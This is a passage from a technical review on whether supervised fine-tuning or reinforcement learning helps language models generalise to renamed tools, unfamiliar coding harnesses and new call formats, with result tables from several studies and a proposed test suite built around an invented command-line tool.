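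They also devised a test they call a fake environment. The prompt tells the model to use numbers, but the scorer accepts only the old words, so a model has to ignore its instructions to pass. The table gives success rates in percent for their Qwen model.

| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
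| SFT, varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| SFT, with written reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| SFT, varied names and reasoning | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

The first row shows that the model was ignoring the part of the prompt that defined the moves. It could still solve the puzzles, and got 93% of them right when the scorer accepted the old words. The definitions had been identical in every training example, so they had never helped to predict the answer. Lin and colleagues found that the models followed the new instructions well at the start of SFT but stopped doing so as training went on.

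The remedy was to choose four random words for the moves in each training example and define them in the prompt, so the model had to read the definitions instead of relying on memorised names. This worked even when the examples contained answers without reasoning. The same approach worked in the card game. Varying the value of the face cards during training raised the Qwen model's success from 23% to 71% in tests where they all counted as 5.

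However, varied names did not help the model understand the puzzle better. On a larger Sokoban grid, its success rate fell from 64% with fixed names to 53% with varied ones. Adding written reasoning to the varied examples raised it to 74%. A model can thus learn to read an interface without getting better at the task behind it. Similarly, a model might always find a command-line tool's renamed flag but still be unable to tell which of two subcommands a difficult request needs.

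The comparison with RL is less convincing than the rest of the study. The table lists varied names only for SFT, so it doesn't show how well RL would do with them. Lin and colleagues' RL run with Llama reached only 43% on the original Sokoban puzzles, which makes it a weak baseline. They also took the written reasoning from a Qwen3 model that they had first trained by RL on each task, so the best SFT results depend partly on RL. And they selected each method's best checkpoint by its average on the test conditions, which tends to inflate all the scores. Finally, the two puzzles have only a handful of moves, so they are much simpler than a tool with dozens of flags.

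*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to data. It studies models that process images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap.

The papers *ToolRL* and *Tool Zero* argue for training tool calling with RL. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that if the SFT examples always present tools in the same way and contain no reasoning, RL's advantage over SFT may be due more to those examples than to the training method. SFT can also do better than RL. With Li and colleagues' Kali Linux commands, SFT improved the model's use of documentation and GRPO did not.

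For tools, the evidence supports only a narrower claim than the slogan. SFT on examples with fixed names and answers without reasoning tends to tie a model to those names, and RL on the same fixed interface usually does so less. The navigation task, the Sokoban puzzles and Lv and colleagues' renamed map tools all support this. But these tests keep the task and change how the prompt describes it, so they give no reason to expect that RL will help a model move to a different tool. Xi and colleagues used RL throughout and found gains of about three points in new environments, while Hua and colleagues used only SFT and found gains of about eleven points on new benchmarks at 32B. The models, data and tests differ too much to conclude that SFT transfers better, but the training method alone clearly doesn't determine how well a model transfers.

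Lin and colleagues also tested whether SFT would work better with a penalty for moving the model too far from the original. The penalty made the model better at following renamed moves, but varying the names helped more. If that holds for command-line tools, a developer with a recipe like NVIDIA's would gain more from renaming the flags from one example to the next and putting the current names in the prompt than from the choice between SFT and GRPO.

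## Coding agents moved to a different harness

A coding agent is a language model that reads and changes the files of a software project through a harness. The same model can run in many harnesses, which have different tool names, argument formats and limits for much the same work. Depending on the harness, a model may have to quote the old and new text, write a patch, or type a shell command to change one line of a file. Moving an agent to another harness changes much of its interface at once but leaves the programming problem the same. Developers make this kind of move in practice, but the results are harder to interpret than those from Lv and colleagues' edits to single tools because many things change together.

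### Correct edits with invented fields

In July 2026, Ronacher described a puzzling error in Pi, an open-source coding harness. Pi's edit tool can make several replacements in one call. The model names a file and gives a list called `edits`, in which each item holds the exact text to find and the text to put in its place. Two new models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, sometimes added a field that the schema doesn't contain:

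```
{
  "path": "some/file.py",
  "edits": [
    {"oldText": "...", "newText": "...", "requireUnique": true}
  ]
}
```

Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again. The invented names kept changing, and Ronacher saw more than a dozen, including `type`, `matchCase`, `notes`, `cost` and `newText2`. In the failed calls he inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, so the model had found the right lines and written the right replacement. Anthropic's older models did not make this error. In Ronacher's experience, Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools when it came out.

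The error depended on what had happened earlier in the session. In his tests, a fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. He could reproduce it only by continuing another user's session, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. Opus 4.8 then failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and turning on strict mode, an option that enforces the schema, eliminated the error. These results come from one developer, who doesn't say how many runs he did, so we can't infer from the 20% how often Pi's users encounter the error.

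### A harness that repairs mistakes

Ronacher hypothesizes that the error comes from training. He thinks Anthropic trained its newer models by RL in Claude Code, the company's own coding harness, or in something very similar. He read the Claude Code client's code and found that it tolerates many errors in tool calls. It accepts `old_str` in place of `old_string`, converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken character codes and silently drops unknown fields. If the training harness does the same, a call with an invented field still changes the file, and the attempt can still earn full reward.

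Nobody outside Anthropic knows which RL method the company used, but GRPO's arithmetic illustrates the argument. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, five of them include an edit with an invented field, and nothing else goes wrong. The way the harness handles the invented field determines how strongly training discourages those five attempts.

| Harness's response to the extra field | Attempts that earn 1 | Total advantage of the five malformed attempts |
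|---|---|---|
| Drops it silently | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Returns an error, and four of the five recover | 9 of 10 | −1.67 |
| Ends the attempt | 5 of 10 | −5 |

In the first row all rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing. The second row is closer to Pi. The one attempt that never recovers gets −3, but the four that do recover get +0.33 each, which also applies to the malformed call. If all five recovered, the total would again be zero. A developer who only switched off the silent repairs might gain little. Subtracting some reward for each rejected call would work better.

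This explains how a bad habit could survive training, but not how it began. Equal reward wouldn't make the invented fields more common either, because in Barzdukas and colleagues' account of RL, it favours whichever behaviour is already more frequent, and most of the model's calls were presumably clean. Ronacher has a second guess that would explain how the habit began. Claude Code's edit tool takes one old string, one new string and an optional setting called `replace_all`, so Opus may have learned that an edit can end with one more field. Pi's format has no such field, so the model would make up a plausible name each time.

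The guess fits the variety of names, since a memorised field would presumably keep the same name. It also fits the position of the errors, because the extra field comes straight after a long passage of quoted code, where the model must either close the object or write a comma and continue. Lv and colleagues' SFT model kept calling a renamed tool by its old name, whereas Opus used Pi's own names correctly but seems to have carried over the structure of the call.

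Older models wrote the same format without the error, so the difficulty of writing code quoted inside nested JSON doesn't alone explain why newer models do worse, though it may contribute.

The hypothesis remains unconfirmed. Anthropic's training environments are private, and Ronacher's post includes no response from the company. He also left out Anthropic's Fable model because he suspected the service might silently pass his requests to Opus, and he ran his tests before Claude Opus 5 came out. Researchers could test the hypothesis properly by training two copies of one model, one in a harness that repairs bad calls and the other in a harness that penalises them, then running both in Pi.

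Ronacher also tried the models for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, except version 5.6, which he couldn't access. None showed this kind of regression, which counts against the idea that training in a company's own harness always makes a model worse in others. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's servers may prevent such errors. In the call format that OpenAI documents for its open models, a marker shows that JSON follows, and the server can then switch to constrained decoding. An invented field is still valid JSON, so this would hide the problem only if the server also enforced the tool's schema.

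### What schema enforcement can hide

In Pi's format, once the model has written `oldText` and `newText`, the schema only allows the object to end. A decoder that enforces the schema therefore blocks the comma that would introduce another field, which is presumably how strict mode removed the error in Ronacher's runs. Strict mode doesn't change the model's parameters, so any preference for an extra field remains and would show again in a harness without strict mode. Claude Code doesn't use strict mode, perhaps because Anthropic limits schema complexity in that mode.

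Constrained decoding also prevents only some errors. A WordPress developer ticket describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn tool schemas into grammars that restrict what a model can write. According to the ticket, these grammars handle field names, types and lists of permitted values, but the providers reject or strip rules such as a minimum value or a maximum length. With a structured version of the LangGraph tool, such a grammar would stop a model from writing `prot` for `port`, but not from choosing port 99999, which doesn't exist, or running `up` when the user needs `dev`.

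It helps even less with a whole shell command, because a schema that requires only a string will accept the misspelled flag in `langgraph dev --prot 8123`. Ronacher mentions that OpenAI's hosted models let developers supply their own grammar for a tool's input. A developer could write one for LangGraph's commands, and the model would get every flag name right even if it had learned none of them.

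### One edit in three formats

The possibility of constrained decoding also makes an informal benchmark from February 2026 harder to interpret. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Can Bölük (2026) kept the models and tasks the same and changed only the edit tool in his own version of Pi. For each task, he introduced a small bug, such as a swapped operator or a missing check, into a file from React, a library for web interfaces. The model got a description of the bug and had to restore the file. Sixteen models each did 180 tasks three times with each edit format.

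The first format was the patch that Codex uses, a block of text that lists removed and added lines under strict rules. The second was the exact replacement that Claude Code uses. Bölük designed the third, which he calls hashline. When the model reads a file, each line arrives with a short tag computed from its content:

```
22:f1|  return "world";
```

To change this line, the model refers to the tag and doesn't have to reproduce the old text.

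Nearly every model did worst with patches. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time, and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline. A tester who had used only patches would have concluded that this model could hardly fix a bug.

Codex models' success with the patch format could come from training, from steering during generation, or from both, so comparing them with Grok doesn't isolate the effect of training. Bölük assumes that OpenAI steers its Codex models towards the format while they generate, much as constrained decoding enforces a schema. Simon Willison, commenting on Ronacher's post, recalls that OpenAI has talked about training its models to use the patch tool. The benchmark also has no scores for any model before and after it learned a format, so it shows that models can fail badly at a format, but not that training on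 a different one made them fail.

The hashline results suggest that a new tool can be easier for a model to use than a familiar one if its design is better. Bölük had only just invented the format, so the models can't have practised it, yet for most of them it matched or beat exact replacement. With hashline, the model has to copy only a few characters, while exact replacement requires it to reproduce the old text down to every space. But Bölük was testing his own invention, and the task of undoing one mechanical change is much simpler than most programming.

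### Fine-tuned models in four harnesses

Ronacher and Bölük worked with models whose training is largely secret. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) compared open models before and after their developers fine-tuned them. They built a layer that translates messages between a harness and a model, so they could run any model in a harness without altering the harness. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub, with one attempt at each and a limit of 100 turns.

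The tests used four harnesses. Most open training data for coding agents comes from OpenHands. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase. The fourth, mini-swe-agent, is about 100 lines long and has no structured tool calls, so the model does everything through shell commands. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with each fine-tuned model's gain over its base model in brackets.

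| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 (+23.6) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 (+25.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 14.0 |
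| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 (+24.5) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego and Nebius learned from recordings made in OpenHands, and the other two learned from different sources. Every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one harness that was new to it. Nex-N1's developers had trained it on several formats, and it scored as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands. But it still lost about half its score in OpenCode and more than two thirds in mini-swe-agent.

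Because the base models' scores vary less, Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence. Qwen3-32B's best and worst scores are 21 points apart, while the gap for each of its three fine-tuned versions is between 28 and 44 points. The gap is 14 points for the other base model and 29 for its fine-tuned version.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because a model that starts at 29% has fewer points to lose than one that starts at 53%. Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, a larger share than any of its fine-tuned versions lost. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores also come from their developers' reports, and Thangarajah and colleagues didn't rerun those tests. In the other three harnesses, SERA's scores are about 9 points apart, compared with 15 for its base model.

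The gains in brackets show that fine-tuning added between 21 and 26 points in OpenHands, and between 11 and 15 on average in the other three harnesses. Roughly half or more of the improvement carried over, and in all but one case the fine-tuned model still beat its base model in the new harness. Much of what these models learned, such as how to find and repair a fault, seems to be useful in any harness, but the rest depended on the harness.

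The one exception is SWE-Lego, which scored ten points below its base model in OpenCode. OpenCode couldn't parse the model's tool calls, and most runs contained no action that the harness could carry out. The score of 8.4% is therefore a poor measure of the model's ability to program. In mini-swe-agent, where it only had to write shell commands, the same model solved 37.6% of the problems, more than any other model. Hao and colleagues found similar format failures when they changed the template.

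NVIDIA's recipe, which penalises any output that isn't valid JSON, could lead to a similar failure. A model trained this way might keep writing JSON after it is moved to a harness that accepts only shell commands. The shell couldn't run that output, even if every subcommand and flag in it were right.

Another problem came from the models' context limit rather than from what they wrote. SERA and Nex-N1 had a context limit of 32,768 tokens, and Claude Code has a fixed output limit of 32,000. If the server sets aside room for the full output, 768 tokens remain for the prompt, far too few for a coding task. Requests failed in Claude Code although they had worked in OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues extended the context limit, and the table shows the scores after this repair. Without it, a tester might have mistaken a wrong setting for a complete failure to generalise.

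The difference that remains after these two problems is harder to explain. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute it to planning. Harnesses differ in whether the model must write a plan first and in how they break the work into steps, and a fine-tuned model may have learned one harness's way of working. As evidence, they gave another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, plans written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its score in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 57.8%. But the planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing anything, so its plans may have contained much of the solution. When Nebius and Nex-N1 wrote their own plans, they gained only about two points in Claude Code and in OpenCode, far less than the gap of almost 25 points between Nex-N1's scores in those two harnesses.

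The researchers acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of planning from the effects of tool schemas, parsers and long-context handling, which change along with it. The study also doesn't test Ronacher's hypothesis about RL in a forgiving harness, because SWE-Lego, the clearest failure, was trained with SFT. It does show that a model can carry one harness's conventions into another without any RL.

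### A model that keeps most of its score

A much larger model lost far less performance when its harness changed. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) ran one version of its 552-billion-parameter model in eight harness configurations, three of which were modes of the company's own harness, with the same tasks and decoding settings. The benchmarks were DeepSWE v1.1, which covers software engineering, and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

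| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, tools called from code | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

The model scored 12% lower on DeepSWE with the worst harness than with the best, and 7% lower on Terminal-Bench. Updates to a harness mattered even less, as four versions of Claude Code gave DeepSWE scores between 68.4 and 69.8. By contrast, Nebius's score fell 59% between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent.

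The two best configurations each offer a single tool that runs shell commands. In Thangarajah and colleagues' study, though, the shell-only harness gave the lowest score for five of the six models. They note that a strong model can solve over 74% of SWE-bench Verified with this harness, so it doesn't prevent good results. Smaller models may depend more on the structure that other harnesses provide.

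DeepSeek-AI takes the results as evidence that its model isn't tied to any one harness, and credits the varied tool schemas and interaction formats in its training data. The figures support the first claim, but DeepSeek-AI was testing its own model, adapted Codex's tool schemas, and gave Pi extra search tools. If the training data included recordings from these harnesses, the test would show that one model can learn many harnesses, but would be weak evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar one. It is also uncertain whether the varied training data caused the result, because the model differs from the 32-billion-parameter ones in size and nearly everything else.

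Even these modest differences can change a ranking. DeepSeek-AI lists its model at 74.2% on DeepSWE in mini-SWE, the harness the benchmark's official setup requires. That puts it just ahead of Claude Opus 5, at 74.0%. Its OpenCode score would have put it behind Kimi K3, listed at 67.5%, though the other models might also have done worse in OpenCode.

These scores count solved tasks, not rejected tool calls. If a harness rejects an edit because the model invented a field, and the model corrects it on the second try, the task still counts as solved. Opus 4.8 could therefore do well on such a benchmark in Pi and still sometimes make the error that Ronacher found.

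## Whether more varied training produces broader competence

DeepSeek-AI's model scored similarly across harnesses, but a single finished model can't show whether varied training data was the reason. Experiments that deliberately change the training data are better evidence. If researchers vary only the formats, names or tools in the data, and performance on unfamiliar interfaces recovers, then narrow data was at least part of the problem. But the model may have just learned more formats, one of which resembles the test, rather than learned to read documentation.

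### More templates, same amount of data

Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment close to this design. The model, a coding agent, has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The developers varied the number of tool-call templates in training but kept the amount of data and the training settings the same. The training formats included JSON, Python-style calls, TypeScript-style interfaces and Qwen's own XML-style format, which lets a model write long passages of code without quoting them inside JSON. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates in the training data.

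The total amount of data was fixed, so more data can't explain the rise. The Qwen Team concludes that varied formats help a model generalise to new ones. But a training set with more templates is also more likely to include one close to the test template. The conclusion would be safer if we knew that none of the training sets contained the test template. SWE-bench Verified measures programming as a whole, so a higher score doesn't show that the model made fewer format errors.

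The developers also tested format-following directly, with prompts and schemas based on five coding harnesses. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote calls in exactly the required format 92.7% of the time on average, and at least 83% in each harness. GLM-4.7 scored 100% in one harness and 0% in another, and GPT-5.2 ranged from 14% to 84%. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.7%, slightly better than Qwen3-Coder-Next. The test probably favours Qwen3-Coder-Next, because Qwen's developers created it and used results from in-house benchmarks like it to guide training.

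The report also covers an earlier stage of training, in which the Qwen Team used recordings of coding agents at work. Adding more recordings from one harness steadily improved the score in that harness, but the improvement carried over only weakly to others. Training in OpenHands helped little in another harness, SWE-agent, while training in SWE-agent helped moderately in OpenHands.

The finished model solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, 71.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 71.3% in OpenHands. These scores are close, but the training data included recordings from all three harnesses, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do in new ones. Its scores varied more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it solved 36.2% of tasks in one version of the Terminus harness and 25.8% in Qwen Code, although its training covered both. Some of that gap comes from the harnesses themselves, because Claude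 Opus 4.5 also did worse in Qwen Code. Nex-N1, which also had mixed-format training, had scores that varied even more between harnesses.

### Training on altered tools

Lv and colleagues also tried to repair their SFT model's failures on edited tools. Their method, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT), alters 30% of the training demonstrations in one of three ways:

- Renaming: another model rewrites tool names and documentation or adds noise to them.
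- Unexpected feedback: a tool returns something unusual, such as a notice that another tool has replaced it, and the demonstration continues with a corrected call.
- Impossible tasks: a tool fails permanently with no substitute, and the demonstration ends with a refusal.

The table shows the results after 800 training steps. The middle three columns give the percentage change in accuracy relative to unedited tools, and the last column gives the share of impossible tasks the model refused.

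| Training | Old use forbidden | Tool replaced | Lookups reversed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Renaming only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Impossible tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

With all three alterations, the model lost far less accuracy than after ordinary SFT, so narrow demonstrations were a large part of the problem. But each alteration mainly reduced the weakness it resembled. For example, demonstrations with unexpected feedback taught the model to switch to a replacement tool, but not to refuse an impossible task. This uneven improvement suggests that the model did not simply learn to pay more attention to everything in its prompt.

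Renaming had a wider effect. It cut the loss on reversed lookups from 28.0% to 10.6%, even though it doesn't change the order in which the tools have to run. This may be because a model has to read a renamed tool's description to identify it, and the description also gives the inputs the tool needs. This suggests that varied names can teach a more general habit of using the documentation.

These tests were fairly close to the training data. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without knowing the specific changes in the tests, but both the training data and the tests included replaced tools and permanent failures. Adding more altered examples did not always help either, as all four results were slightly worse when these examples made up 40% of the data than at 30%.

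Robustness also declined with longer training. On the test that forbids a tool's old use, the PAFT model scored 28.6% above the baseline after 200 steps but 4.1% below it after 800. Forbidding the old use can't make the questions easier, so the baseline for the 200-step figure is probably the ordinary SFT model's accuracy on unedited tools. If so, PAFT had made the model better overall at 200 steps, as well as more robust. The experiment applied PAFT only to SFT, so it doesn't show whether a GRPO-trained model would benefit.

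### The same request with different tools

A model can also learn to associate a request with a particular tool and keep choosing it when a better one becomes available. Suppose a model learns to start LangGraph's server with `up` when that is the only subcommand available. If `dev` is then added, the model has to compare the two instead of repeating its old answer.

*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of training examples to teach this. Both examples in a pair contain the same request, but the available tools differ. In some pairs, the first example has no suitable tool, so the model should answer directly, and the second has one. In others, the first has only a weak tool, and the second adds a stronger one. For a question about New York's best restaurants and their cuisines, the weak tool might list the restaurants but not the cuisines. The model also learns to rank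 the available tools before writing a call.

The researchers tested every combination of familiar and unfamiliar requests and tools. The table gives GenTool's average gain in choosing the right tool, in percentage points, over the strongest alternative training method.

| | Tool seen in training | Tool not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Request seen in training | +34.1 | +18.4 |
| Request not seen in training | +3.2 | +2.8 |

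For the familiar requests, the available tools have changed and the answer from training is now wrong, so a model that memorised which answer goes with which request will fail. GenTool helped most on these requests. On new requests, where there is no old answer to repeat, the gain was only about three points, whether or not the tool was familiar. GenTool therefore seems to stop models from repeating memorised answers more than it improves their choice of tools in general.

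In another experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned models only on examples involving the tools and requests in the test. Llama-3.1-8B then chose the right tool only 17.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% before fine-tuning and 90.2% with the full GenTool data. Two of the other three models also scored lower than they had before fine-tuning. The narrow training set was smaller, so lack of variety isn't the only possible cause. But too little data alone would be more likely to leave a model near its original score than far below it. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on memorising tools instead of understanding how to use them.

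### Variety compared with quantity

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Quantity*, argue that a small, varied dataset is better than a large, repetitive one. Their method, TDScaling, groups tools by the service they belong to and picks services that together cover as many functions as possible. As it generates examples, it steers towards domains and styles of reasoning that are still rare in the data. To measure how evenly the examples cover the domains, the researchers calculate the entropy, where p is the share of examples in each domain:

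```
H = - sum over domains of p × log(p)
```

H is higher when there are more domains and when the examples are spread more evenly across them. TDScaling's data scored 4.25, compared with 2.15 for a baseline dataset.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on their data and on three other datasets. They averaged the scores on four tests of tool use: multi-turn function calls from BFCL and three customer-service domains.

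| Training data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.5 |
| APIGen-MT | 5,000 | 42.8 |
| Simia | 5,000 | 45.3 |
| TOUCAN | 5,000 | 45.9 |
| TDScaling | 500 | 49.0 |
| TDScaling | 5,000 | 52.5 |

TDScaling did better with a tenth of the data. It also raised the model's average on coding tests from 31.0 to 35.0, whereas each of the other datasets lowered it. But besides being more varied, its examples were nearly twice as complex by the researchers' own measure, and some let the model write and run code. When Chen and colleagues removed only the step that selects services for wide coverage, the average across tool-use and coding tests fell from 38.8 to 36.8. Removing the steering and the code tool as well lowered it to 32.2. Wider coverage alone therefore explains only part of the advantage. Quantity still mattered too, since the larger TDScaling dataset did better than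 the smaller one.

*HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler comparison. The model was trained to find a function in a software project from a short description and write a comment there. One training set had 500 recordings from 500 projects, and the other had 500 recordings from seven projects. Training on the more varied set led to better results on SWE-bench. Recordings from the same projects as the test gave no such advantage, so the benefit didn't come from memorising those projects. The result is less certain because the test was a small, easier subset of SWE-bench. The harness and its tools also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would do better in a new harness.

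### When the format is part of the skill

Format can matter even when it seems incidental to the task. Xie and colleagues removed the string-replacement actions, which edit files, from the training recordings for their function-finding task, so that the model described its plan in a message instead of writing it into the code. The model still practised searching the project and locating the function, but its performance on SWE-bench collapsed after this training.

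SWE-bench requires a change to the code, so a model that finds the fault but can't edit the file gets no credit. The researchers conclude that the model has to learn to produce edits. Their change went further than a change of layout because it removed practice with an entire tool. A similar problem could arise if a developer trained a model to explain which LangGraph flag a user needs, but never to write the command. The model might know that `--port` sets the port and still fail to produce a command that the harness can run.

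Xie and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the layout of the training recordings. Recordings of OpenAI's o3-mini often put the reasoning in one turn and the tool call in the next. A model trained on them learned to produce turns that contained only reasoning, and stopped calling tools. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the call that followed, training on the same recordings improved the model's performance on SWE-bench. The original recordings all showed successful work, so checking their final results would not have revealed the problem.

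Even with varied data, a model still needs practice in a usable format. The models in these experiments were also trained and tested in the same harness, so their success with its editing tool may not carry over to a harness that expects patches.

### One format for every tool

If a model needs practice with each format, developers can reduce the practice needed by using only one. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted all of their tool-use data to the Qwen3 template. They argue that when the same operation appears in several formats, the model has to learn each one separately, which makes transfer between tasks harder. With a single format, the harness also needs only one parser.

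An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained in four stages, on mathematics, search, online retail and instruction-following. The table shows how its scores changed on questions that require search and on two customer-service tests. The retail stage used data from the retail domain, not from telecom.

| After training in | Search (NQ) | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.0 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
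| Search | 45.2 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| Online retail | 14.6 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Instruction-following | 33.5 | 29.6 | 45.9 |

Using one format didn't make skills transfer reliably between tasks. Training on search didn't help with retail or telecom, although it raised the score on a third customer-service test from 3.3 to 30.8. Training on retail helped greatly with telecom, which has different tools but a similar kind of task, but it also reduced the search score by two thirds.

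The model regained more than half of its lost search performance after instruction-following training that included no search data. It had evidently not lost the skill altogether, much as Barzdukas and colleagues' models could still answer questions they had begun to refuse. A shared template does not prevent this kind of interference.

A single format is a sensible choice for a developer who controls the harness, because the model never has to use another one and its training can focus on choosing tools and values. But success in that format doesn't show whether the model could use a different one, and Hao and colleagues' SFT model could not. To find out whether standardisation teaches a transferable skill, researchers could train one copy of a model in a single format and another in many, using the same tasks, then test both in a format neither has seen.

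### Training the planning instead of the interface

Thangarajah and colleagues propose a different way to make coding agents less dependent on a harness. They distinguish explicit planning, where the model writes a plan before it acts, from implicit planning, which covers how it divides up the work, when it stops exploring and how it responds to failures. Harnesses shape both kinds of planning, and the researchers argue that a model that learns to plan well for itself should depend less on one harness's conventions.

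The researchers used their translation layer, DCAS, to run GLM-4.7, an open model, inside Claude Code. GLM-4.7 wrote a plan for fixing a problem from GitHub and then carried it out. The researchers kept 576 recordings in which the fix worked and made two training sets from them. One had 14,162 examples from the planning phase only, and the other had 36,259 examples from both planning and execution.

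DCAS reports that a model fine-tuned on planning-aware recordings from one harness improved consistently in several others. A model can therefore improve in a new harness without training on varied interfaces. The recordings are only partly independent of their original harness, though, because they all still include Claude Code's tools and conventions.

The improvement also may not come from planning, since a smaller model could learn better programming from the recordings of a capable model solving real problems. Neither training set contains the fixes without the plans, so comparing the two can't show whether the plans were necessary. Even a consistent improvement doesn't necessarily make a model less dependent on its harness. If its score rises by ten points in every harness, the gaps between harnesses stay the same.

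### Repairs outside the model

Developers can also make tool calls more reliable without training the model, by renaming the tools. PA-Tool, a method from Lee, Song and colleagues, has the model generate several names for a tool from its description and adopts the one that the other candidates cluster around most closely. A harness for LangGraph could do the same with the `--no-browser` flag, showing the model a more familiar name and translating it back before running the command.

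Replacing a tool's names with familiar ones may help a model a great deal, but it does so by fitting the tool to what the model already knows. If a model succeeds only after the change, it hasn't learned to use the original names, which is evidence that it depends on familiar ones.

SchemaShield-Lite, the repair system that Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy tested, checks each call against the tool's schema and has the model try again if the call is invalid. On their sample of BFCL tasks, it raised the score from 0.580 to 0.805. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the gain came from the added checks and retries. The model may have contributed by using the error messages to correct itself, but it could already do that.

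The higher score measures the whole system, so it is the relevant one for a developer who will deploy the model with these repairs, but it doesn't show how well the model understands the tool on its own.

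## Tests that separate understanding from memorised patterns

To find out what the model itself learned from fine-tuning, a tester needs tasks where relying on shortcuts and following the documentation produce different answers. A made-up tool suits this better than LangGraph because it can't have been in any model's earlier training data, and the tester can change its behaviour and documentation together.

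### Ten tests for an invented tool

Suppose a tester writes a small program called `brindle`, which shows the files in a folder as a local website. This is its complete documentation:

```
brindle serve FOLDER   show FOLDER as a local website
  --port N             use port N (default 4600)
  --delay N            wait N seconds before starting
  --limit N            stop N seconds after you enter the command
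brindle check FOLDER   list the broken links in FOLDER
```

The tester fine-tunes a model on several thousand requests, always with this text in the prompt. Each request to serve a folder sets one flag. For "Serve docs on port 8123", the reference command is `brindle serve docs --port 8123`. A shortcut policy can earn full reward on these requests with three rules: a number after "port" goes with `--port`, a number after "wait" goes with `--delay`, and a number after "for" goes with `--limit`. The table compares these rules with a policy that works from the documentation.

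| Test | Shortcut policy | Documentation reader | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value: port 7391 | `--port 7391` | `--port 7391` | Both |
| Unseen combination: port 8123, for 60 seconds | `--port 8123 --limit 60` | `--port 8123 --limit 60` | Both |
| Documentation renames `--port` to `--listen` | `--port 8123`, which the tool rejects | `--listen 8123` | Reader |
| `--delay` and `--limit` swap meanings; serve for 60 seconds | `--limit 60`, which now delays the start | `--delay 60` | Reader |
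| `--port` becomes the random string `--zk4q` | `--port 8123`, which the tool rejects | `--zk4q 8123` | Reader |
| Tool now requires `--port=8123` | `--port 8123`, which the tool rejects | `--port=8123` | Reader |
| No documentation in the prompt | `--port 8123` | Has nothing to work from, so it should ask | Shortcut |
| Sibling tool `tansy`, which sets the port with `--gate` | Has no rule, and may borrow `--port` | `--gate 8123` | Reader |
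| Outdated documentation; the error message names `--listen` | Repeats `--port 8123` | Tries `--port`, then `--listen` | Reader |
| Predict the effect of `--delay 10 --limit 5` | Has no rule from commands to effects | The site never appears | Reader |

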